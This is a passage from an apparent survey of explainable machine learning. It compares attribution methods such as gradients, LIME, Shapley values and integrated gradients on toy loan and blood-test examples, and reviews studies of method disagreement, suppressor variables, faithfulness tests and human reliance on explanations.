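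All these calculations require the probability of a given text, which many commercial models do not reveal. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) removes parts of the prompt and uses a smaller, openly available model to calculate the probability of text that a closed model generated. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate to the smaller model's results. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores measure how parts of the prompt affect the text's probability under the smaller model. If the closed model misinterpreted a sentence that the smaller one interprets correctly, the explanation may not identify that sentence.

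## How the methods differ on the same decision

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a low income or high debts, and an applicant has both. If x₁ = 1 stands for a low income and x₂ = 1 for high debts, the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. It is also smooth, so it has gradients. The applicant's instance is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with neither problem. A second bank refuses only people who have both problems, so its function is x₁x₂, and it would refuse her too.

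In each function the two features play the same role, so one number in the table applies to both:

| Method | First bank: either problem is enough | Second bank: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out difference | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| LIME, σ = 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
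| Counterfactual explanation | Change both | Change either one |
| Sufficient explanation | Either one | Both together |

For the first bank, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at the instance. Along the straight line from the baseline to the instance, the derivative falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average, the integrated gradient, is 1/2. The LIME rows come from a linear model with an intercept, fitted to the four combinations of present and absent features. In the fit, each combination with one feature absent has weight w = e^{−1/σ²}, and the combination with both absent has weight w². The least-squares solution gives each feature a coefficient of w/(1 + w) for the first bank and 1/(1 + w) for the second.

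Shapley values and integrated gradients are the same for both banks, although the applicant would need different advice from each bank. Gradients and leave-one-out differences do differ, but one bank gets two zeros, as would a bank that refused everybody. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation gives no tangible information about a classifier unless the classifier's developer also asserts that the classifier is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This objection applies less to counterfactual explanations, because each one gives the classifier's decision for at least one other input.

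### Where the differences come from

All the numbers for the first bank depend on the baseline used for absent features. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the two features share a total of 1. With an average over all four combinations as the baseline, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's treatment of "1 OR 1", they share only 1/4, so each gets 1/8. If the applicant compares herself with someone who has a good income but high debts, both features get 0, because the bank would refuse that person too.

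LIME's answer also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. As σ grows from nearly zero, the first bank's weights rise from 0, which matches the gradient, towards 1/2, the Shapley value. Even when all samples are weighted equally, LIME's surrogate differs from the Shapley surrogate because its constant is 1/4 instead of 0, so it gives the applicant a score of 1.25.

Each feature adds 1 by itself, and the interaction term −x₁x₂ subtracts 1. Leave-one-out differences subtract the full 1 from each feature's attribution, giving 0. Shapley values subtract half from each, giving 1/2. Adding each feature alone to the baseline leaves out the interaction, so each attribution is 1.

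Shapley values and integrated gradients divide some interactions differently. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), with the same baseline, whichever feature arrives second adds the whole output of 1, so each Shapley value is 1/2. The integrated gradients are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac13,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac23$$

so they divide the product in proportion to the exponents. The plain gradient is (1, 2), and both leave-one-out differences are 1.

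Economists had studied both divisions as ways of sharing a joint cost. According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), Shapley values with a single baseline match the Shapley–Shubik method and satisfy demand monotonicity, while integrated gradients match the Aumann–Shapley method and satisfy proportionality. Demand monotonicity means that if increasing a feature never lowers the output, it never lowers that feature's attribution either. Integrated gradients violate this for min(x₁, x₂). When x₂ is 2 and x₁ rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 2, but the attribution of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.

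Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs. If a score is the cube of an applicant's combined income from two jobs, and the jobs pay 1 and 2 units, the score is 27. Integrated gradients assigns 9 to the first job and 18 to the second, in proportion to the pay. The Shapley values are 10 and 17. That split is harder to justify when the bank treats income from both jobs the same, though neither method is better for every function.

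Some methods also depend on how a program computes the function. One relevance rule, for example, gives each factor of a product half of the product's relevance. If the first bank's program adds x₁ and x₂ and subtracts their product, each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If it instead computes the same function as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), the product is zero for this applicant, so the constant 1 gets all the relevance and both features get 0. Gradients, Shapley values and LIME each give the same answer for both programs.

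### Theorems that connect the methods

Three attempts to unify the methods cover different parts of the field. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) covers four methods for neural networks: gradient times input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule of relevance propagation and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. It proves that the last two also multiply the input, or its distance from the baseline, by a modified gradient.

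Lundberg and Lee described relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero. Ancona and colleagues show that for an input of zeros to have this effect, the network must have no biases and its activation functions must output 0 for an input of 0. They leave out saliency maps because absolute values hide negative evidence. They also leave out methods made for particular architectures or activation functions, such as Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

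Their most general result concerns a property they call sensitivity-n. A method has it if its attributions for any n features add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They prove that the four methods, and leaving out one feature at a time, satisfy this for every n only if the model is linear, in which case all five give the same answer. The first bank shows how the property can fail for a nonlinear model. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1.

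For a nonlinear model, no method can assign scores that add up, for every set of features, to the change in output when that set is removed. Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely the summed scores followed the actual changes, using 100 random sets of each size. Leaving out one feature at a time worked best for small sets, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly because the network behaved almost linearly.

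*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) has a broader scope, covering 26 methods that all remove features. Three independent choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it observes, and how it summarizes the results. The behaviour may be one prediction or the error over a whole data set, so the framework includes global methods. The answers for the first bank, 0, 1/2 and 1, differ only in how the methods summarize the results. Because the choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could combine them into more than 60 new methods.

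Under the framework, some methods do not fully remove a feature. For tables of numbers, LIME replaces a value in one range with a value from another, so the replacement still depends on the original. The framework does not cover gradients or relevance propagation, because they do not remove sets of features.

This classification alone does not show which choices are best. Covert and colleagues argue for replacing absent features with values drawn from their conditional distribution, because they find it the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal distribution on causal grounds, and consistency with those axioms does not refute their argument.

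Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, include both gradients and removal. They describe eight methods as fitting a weighted sum to the classifier in some neighbourhood of the instance:

| Methods | Neighbourhood | What the weighted sum should match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Small random changes to all features | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Small random changes to all features | Outputs |
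| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The whole input scaled down towards zero | Slopes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Features switched to zero | Outputs |

DeepLIFT and relevance propagation do not fit this description, because their results can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and unsigned saliency maps do not fit either.

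Occlusion fits Han and colleagues' framework only loosely. For the first bank it gives both features a weight of 0, so its weighted sum for (1, 0) is 0, but the classifier outputs 1. The framework still assigns it zero error, because Han and colleagues compare the weights with the changes in output and not with the output itself. This breaks their own condition that the error should be zero only when the two functions agree. Their version of LIME also has no constant term, so it would give each of the first bank's features a weight between 1/2 and 2/3, whereas the version with a constant gives at most 1/2.

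They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly, unless the classifier is as simple as the explanation. For any weighted sum g with a constant, g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(0, 0) is zero, but for the first bank's f it is −1. The errors on the four kinds of applicant must account for this difference, so g is wrong by at least 1/4 for at least one kind. The theorem doesn't identify where the bad neighbourhood lies. Its proof uses a line from the instance to the input where the explanation fits worst, which may be an input that nobody cares about.

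The unifications also lead to opposite advice. Han and colleagues recommend methods that exactly recover any classifier that is a weighted sum. For the earlier score 2x₁ − 3x₂, the gradient returns the weights 2 and −3, while integrated gradients and LIME multiply them by the applicant's values and return 8 and −3. Han and colleagues therefore prefer gradients or SmoothGrad for continuous features. Ancona and colleagues usually prefer the multiplied values, because they show what each feature contributed. Both positions are reasonable, since the weights are suited to a different question, namely how much the score changes when a feature changes.

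### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the numbers assigned to features by different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

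Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, four of which compare the k top features. Suppose two explanations of a refusal list these three:

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts (−) | Debts (+) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Age (−) |
| 3 | Years in job (+) | Income (+) |

Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debts have the same rank, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only income has the same sign, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature has both the same rank and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. The two remaining measures compare the order of all the features, or of those a user selects. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

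"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measures agreement among LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets (COMPAS risk labels and German loan applicants), news sentences and photographs. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, as one would expect if one pair measures sensitivity and the other measures contributions. Disagreement was greater for the loan data, which have 20 features instead of seven. It was greatest for text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

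For photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 over patches, while the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over single pixels.

Some of the measures need a comparison with chance. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Random lists share 3.6 features on average, which gives a feature agreement of about 0.71, while random rankings would have a rank agreement of only 0.14. The moderately high feature agreement on this data set is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree.

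In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently its paper was published. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

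Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of the responses about daily work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution. The figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem. Seven had personal rules, five did not know what to do, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample shows that the difficulty exists but is too small to show how common each response is.

Other experiments found similar disagreement. In 2021, Michael Neely and colleagues reported low rank correlations between LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and other methods. Han and colleagues later found the same division between sensitivity and contribution methods on data about life expectancy and home loans. Two of them had worked on the earlier study, so their work extends the result to new data but is not an independent replication.

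*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the classifier so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement between methods is not evidence that they are correct. Leave-one-out differences and the gradient agree perfectly about the first bank, yet both miss the two reasons the applicant was refused. Training for agreement also changes the classifier, so it cannot explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made.

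### Choosing by question and by test

Much of the disagreement between methods disappears once the user says what she wants to know. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, someone has $100,000 in an investment that grows by 5% in ten years and $1,000 in one that grows tenfold. Most of her final capital comes from the first, but another dollar would earn far more in the second.

For a refused applicant, the choice could look like this:

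| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher income help? | Gradient |
| What would have led to an approval? | Counterfactual explanation |
| Which facts were enough for the refusal? | Sufficient explanation |
| Why is my score lower than the average customer's? | Shapley values or integrated gradients, with the average customer as baseline |

Averaging the results of several methods would not help her. For the first bank, the average of a zero gradient and a Shapley value of 1/2 is 1/4, which is not the answer to any of these questions.

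A developer can use measured faithfulness to choose between methods that measure the same thing, provided the test measures it too. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method rated least important and checked how little the prediction changed. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best, so a developer could make either group score best by choosing the test.

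How two methods compare can also depend on how many features are altered. Ancona and colleagues tested this on an image of a handwritten zero. Altering the pixels chosen by leaving out one at a time lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, altering those chosen by integrated gradients lowered it more. Someone who wants the few most important pixels would therefore choose the leave-one-out method, and someone interested in the joint effect of many would choose integrated gradients.

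Research on how people explain things to each other suggests further criteria. In a 2019 review of work in philosophy and the social sciences, Tim Miller concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect a few selected causes, not a complete list. This favours counterfactual explanations, short lists and a baseline that matches the comparison the person has in mind. Covert and colleagues find similar support for removing features, since people often judge a cause by imagining what would have happened without it.

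These findings can guide the form of an explanation, but a short, contrastive explanation can still be false or leave out a second reason that would be enough on its own for a refusal.

### The case against choosing the most plausible explanation

Users who choose the most plausible of several conflicting explanations may miss the classifier's errors. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen two explanations of a refused loan. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted against refusal. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. If a user picks the first because it is plausible, they will not learn from it if the classifier treats bankruptcy wrongly, and finding such errors is one of the main reasons to ask for an explanation.

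Ancona and colleagues also point out that people who judge maps by eye favour methods that match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network better. For example, the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, so a map that highlighted the horse would have looked more sensible than the correct one.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. Galinkin also warns that developers may choose between equally accurate models by how pleasing their explanations are. A company that can run six methods and publish one has an additional motive to choose the one that gives the applicant's age the least weight.

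Choosing the question, method and baseline before seeing any results removes most of this freedom. The plausibility of an explanation can still be a reason to investigate afterwards. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study noticed that an explanation gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. The next step would be to change those features and run the classifier again, rather than switch to a method that gives a more acceptable explanation.

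## Whether the explanations are correct and useful

People can misread an explanation even when the question, method and baseline are fixed in advance, partly because a classifier can depend on a feature unrelated to the class it predicts.

### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a laboratory tests blood for a disease. The signal z is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and both are equally common. The instrument drifts from day to day by an amount η, so its reading is x₁ = z + η. The technician also runs a blank sample, which contains no blood and records only the drift, so x₂ = η. A classifier that uses only the blank is right half the time. If the drift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a classifier that uses only the blood reading is right 69% of the time. A classifier that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, so it is always right.

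The blank reading is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class but helps a classifier remove noise from another feature. It is informative only once the blood reading is known. A blood reading of 4 could come from a sick patient on a day with a drift of 3 or a healthy patient on a day with a drift of 5, and the blank reading distinguishes the two cases. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues used examples like this to warn against using a linear model's weights to judge which features are related to the class.

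Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what popular explanation methods return for a more general version of this problem. For a sick patient with a reading of 4 and a blank of 3, the classifier's score is 1, and the results are:

| Method | Blood reading | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, from the average patient | +4 | −3 |
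| Shapley values, marginal | +4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, conditional | +0.88 | +0.12 |
| Change to the nearest counterfactual | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance with the classifier's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the last method assigns zero to the blank. Haufe and colleagues had proposed this method under the name Pattern, and it measures how each feature varies together with the output over the training data. The counterfactual in the table is the nearest point on the decision boundary by straight-line distance. With the weighted absolute distance of Wachter and colleagues, only the blood reading would change, because it varies more than the blank, though neither change would cure the patient.

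Wilming and colleagues add that looking only at the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem, since a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. But this depends on the units. If both features are measured in standard deviations, the informative one always has the larger weight in their two-feature problem, although the suppressor's weight still isn't zero.

With more features, the ranking can be wrong too. Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). The class determined a pattern in the top left and bottom left corners, while an unrelated pattern of random strength covered the top left and top right corners. A good classifier therefore uses the top right corner to remove the unrelated pattern from the top left. They trained linear classifiers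 on 100 data sets of 1,000 images each, and scored every explanation method by how often it ranked a pixel related to the class above an unrelated one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Pattern and three related methods, which all use correlations in the training data, came close to a perfect score. SHAP, relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time, levelled off at about 0.6, and Anchors also did badly. Relevance propagation and permutation importance even gave less weight to the bottom left corner, which contained a clean signal, than to the top right corner, which contained none.

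Two of the best-scoring methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, can explain a single image, but the maps they produced for single images closely matched their maps for the whole data set and barely resembled the images. The methods avoided the suppressors largely by describing the data set as a whole, so an individual applicant would learn little from them about her own case.

### An accurate account of the model

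Defenders of the other methods can reply that the classifier does compute x₁ − x₂. Raising the blank reading by 1 while holding the blood reading fixed lowers the score by 1, so a weight of −1 is a correct explanation of the model. On this view, the benchmark penalizes methods for describing the classifier accurately. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that attributions can be faithful to the model or to the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. For example, an engineer deciding which measurements the laboratory must keep recording needs to know that the classifier uses the blank.

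Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can matter for debugging, but they object that in practice the blood and blank readings do not change independently. On a day with more drift, both rise and the score stays the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) applies this objection to discrimination. A hiring program that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be favouring men, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another feature, such as a test on which men score higher for reasons unrelated to the job. Deleting applicants' sex from the data would reduce discrimination in the first case but could introduce it in the second, and the attribution alone does not show which case applies.

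These objections undermine a use that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME, in which a doctor decides whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the symptoms that led to it. A doctor who learned that a blank sample counted against the disease might reject a classifier that is always right. The objections do not show that gradients or Shapley values describe a classifier incorrectly.

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for such uses, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a non-zero attribution only to features that are statistically associated with the class. This is too strict for some problems. If the class is the xor of two random bits, neither bit alone is associated with it, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both bits zero attribution. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that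 interactions between features can create information that no single feature carries, and Wilming and colleagues concede that their definition may not suit non-linear problems.

Later benchmarks therefore include non-linear problems. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) hides shapes made of four blocks in noisy images, so the informative pixels are known. In *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running such tests, smoothing the noise turns background pixels into suppressors by making them correlate with pixels of the shape. This lowered the explanation methods' scores, as in the linear benchmark. Haufe and colleagues report that PatternGAM and PatternLocal, two extensions of Pattern to non-linear models, have improved on existing methods in tests with known answers.

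*Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations of image classifiers depend more on how visually striking a feature is than on whether it is informative. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which methods highlighted some image features whether they were informative, were a nuisance or had been absent during training. The horse classifier did use the copyright tag as a shortcut, since removing the tag changed its decisions. But a classifier may also use a watermark only to cancel the disturbance it causes, and *Feature salience* points out that attributions cannot distinguish this from a shortcut. Engineers have to test the classifier on images without the watermark, and even then a classifier that had learned to cancel it might not become less accurate.

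### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

Suppressors mislead people who want to learn about the world. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some attributions can be equally misleading about the classifier, if the user wants to know how a small change in a feature affects its output.

Their theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, for any classifier that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole classifier. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

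With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Suppose three lenders look only at income and use an income of zero as the baseline:

| Lender | Approval probability at zero income | At $40,000 | Slightly above $40,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | Rises | +0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | Falls | +0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | Rises | −0.2 |

An applicant who earns $40,000 should try to earn more if she applies to A but not if she applies to B, which might offer subsidized loans to people with middle incomes. Her attribution is the same for both. A and C respond in the same way to a small rise in her income, but their attributions have opposite signs. When there are more features, linearity allows the same examples to be built for any one feature.

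The theorem treats the user's task as a choice between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of recognizing a classifier for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the probability of recognizing one for which the second is true, each measured on the classifier where the user does worst. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

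$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\leq 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and reaches the same limit. The result requires that the possible classifiers include functions that behave in any chosen way near the instance and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs can represent such functions. The baseline must also include some inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest. Han and colleagues had proved that an explanation must fit some neighbourhood badly, but they did not identify which one. This result shows that the poor fit can occur right around the instance.

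Because a guarantee that fails for the worst classifier may still hold for most, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider average performance on the functions ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the instance is x = 1. If the baseline consists of −0.8 and +0.8 in equal parts, the attribution and the slope have different signs for 31% of these functions. They state that this error rate is always above 25% for a range of baselines, but it can be lower if the baseline's average is well above zero. With a single baseline of 0.9, which is in their range, the signs differ for only about 1% of the functions. A baseline close to the instance makes the attribution much more informative about small changes.

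They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, and explained 20 instances per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find out whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of these tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

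Part of this failure arises because the experiment treated a high positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That rule fails even for a linear classifier. In the earlier example of a loan decision, an applicant with a below-average income had an attribution of −2 for income when the baseline was the average applicant, although earning more would have raised her score. If the baseline is instead the lowest value of every feature, the sign is right for any linear classifier, because no value lies below the baseline. This may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that other researchers do interpret attributions this way, so the experiment is good evidence against a common practice.

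The theorem does not apply to several tasks. All the methods recover the behaviour of a linear classifier if the user divides each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. SHAP can still divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, as its axioms require.

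For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the classifier on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether an image network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, this test would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. But an applicant who asks about one particular raise needs only one run.

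### Tests that delete features

Many researchers measure faithfulness by deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Deletion creates unnatural inputs, so accuracy may fall because the inputs are unlike the training data rather than because important information is missing. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the highest-ranked features from every training and test image and trains a new classifier on the altered training images, so the test images resemble those the classifier learned from.

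However, as with leaving out a single feature, the retrained classifier can compensate for what is missing. Suppose the bank's data lists income in both dollars and euros, and its classifier uses only the dollar column. An explanation that ranks that column first is correct. But if the bank deletes the column and retrains, the new classifier will use the euro column and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation will score no better than one that ranked a useless feature first.

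The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If an explanation method marks exactly the strokes of each handwritten digit, deleting them leaves a hole in the shape of the digit, and the retrained network can classify the image from that shape. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills in deleted pixels from their surroundings so that the holes are harder to recognize.

None of these changes deals with suppressors. In the blood test, replacing the blank by its average lowers the accuracy from 100% to 69%, and retraining the classifier without it has the same effect. An explanation therefore scores better on either evaluation for ranking the blank highly. Wilming and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pixel flipping and permutation importance. This scoring is right for someone who wants to know what the classifier depends on. Haufe and colleagues object to treating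 a good score as evidence that an explanation is correct for every purpose, since the test and the explanation leave out the same facts about the data.

They also note that faithfulness measures often rank the same methods differently, so developers can pick the measure that most favors their own method. An artificial problem with a known answer removes some of this freedom, but its designer still decides what counts as the answer. For example, the benchmark with suppressors gives a perfect score for finding the pixels related to the class, but the plain weights would get that score if the benchmark tested for the pixels the classifier uses.

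### Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without improving people's decisions. To measure whether it improves them, researchers compare the decisions of people who see only the classifier's prediction with those of people who also see an explanation. They often also test people without the classifier and the classifier on its own.

Higher accuracy alone does not show that explanations help people detect errors. Suppose a classifier gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. People who follow 70% of its advice, whether or not it is right, make 62 correct decisions. If an explanation makes all the advice more convincing and they follow 90% of it, they make 74 correct decisions, but they reject only 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 6. Following all of the advice would give them 80 correct decisions. A study of appropriate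 reliance therefore has to report how often people follow the advice separately for correct and incorrect advice.

In a 2021 study of human-AI teams, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the program's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Haufe and colleagues cite this study among a growing number in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and programs. In some of these studies, people's trust in a program after reading explanations was also unrelated to how well the program performed.

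Expertise in machine learning does not necessarily prevent overreliance. Galinkin cites Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists misused explanation tools such as SHAP and relied on them too much. He also cites studies in which people given algorithmic advice did worse than both unaided people and the algorithm alone. Those studies concern advice in general, so explanations are not necessarily the cause.

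Some experiments instead test whether explanations help people understand the classifier. In a 2022 study by Siddhant Arora and colleagues, participants edited hotel reviews to make a BERT classifier less confident while keeping the opinion clear to human readers. According to Galinkin, LIME and integrated gradients did not improve their ability to do this. The weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT on all reviews helped significantly more. One likely reason is that an explanation of a single review covers only the words in it, while a list of weights for the whole vocabulary also shows words that participants could add. The result is evidence against local explanations for this task, which differs from the task of a refused applicant.

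Such problems also appeared at the Dutch insurer Achmea, where Collaris, Vink and van Wijk built two dashboards for fraud investigators (*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, 2018). The company had trained a classifier on about 40,000 sick leave policies with 49 features. Only 129 policies were labelled as fraudulent, although the company estimated that up to 5% of its insurance policies involved fraud. At a rate of 5%, about 2,000 of the sick leave policies would have been fraudulent, most of them labelled as honest. The classifier combined 100 random forests of 500 decision trees each and had an error of 27.7%.

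The dashboards used three kinds of explanation. The first followed the policy down each tree and, at each branch, credited the feature tested there with the change in the share of fraud cases. If a test on the length of sickness led from a group with 10% fraud to one with 25%, that feature was credited with 15 percentage points. The second varied one feature at a time and plotted the prediction. The third extracted a few decision rules that held for similar policies.

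Each kind of explanation pointed to different features as the most important. The plots were mostly flat, because the classifier used many features together and changing one made little difference. Placeholder values such as 9999, which the company used for missing data, affected some of the rules. One rule tested whether a sickness had lasted less than 50 years, which was true of every policy with a real value.

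Five fraud experts saw the dashboards and were very positive, especially about the rules. They did not question the explanations even when the researchers prompted them to, and neither did the company's data scientists. The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. Collaris and colleagues warn that this makes user approval a dangerous way to evaluate explanations. They also claim that the dashboards greatly speed up the work, but they base this on the experts' opinions and report no measurements of time or fraud cases found.

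### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that organizations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few whole-number points. A separate explanation that agreed with the classifier on every input could replace the classifier. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person affected cannot tell when. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people read the model itself.

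This argument applies most strongly to surrogates. A counterfactual explanation is true of the decision, although it may leave out other reasons. Even so, someone who has the complete rule can work out every counterfactual herself.

Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She found that complex models often have little or no advantage on carefully prepared tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

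Older results give her some support. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the small trees that TREPAN extracted were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the neural networks, and more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. So the usual algorithm had missed small trees that were fairly accurate. But four small data sets are too few to settle the matter, and a hospital may still consider a 3-point loss of accuracy too large.

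An accurate linear model can still be too large to interpret. Martens and Provost's linear classifier for web pages was more accurate than their nonlinear one, but it had tens of thousands of word weights, too many for anyone to read. A linear model is interpretable in Rudin's sense only if it also has few weights.

Haufe and colleagues also object that people can misread even a very short model. The blood test's classifier is a single subtraction, yet a doctor can still wrongly conclude from it that the blank is related to the disease. The same mistake is possible with generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider the supposed choice between accuracy and interpretability misleading, although they grant that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. Rudin's proposal ensures that people know what the classifier computes,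 but they still need to know how the data came about.

For photographs and free text, a short rule over pixels or words can rarely compete with a neural network, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning and a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Developers therefore have little choice but to explain a complex model, and they can check an explanation by changing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. In credit, insurance and criminal justice, where most data come in tables, an organization can train a short model alongside the complex one and compare the two on new cases. Achmea's classifier had about 1.3 million tests in its trees and still had an error of 27.7%. Collaris and colleagues give no figure for a simpler model, so it is unclear whether the investigators needed explanations of such a complex one.
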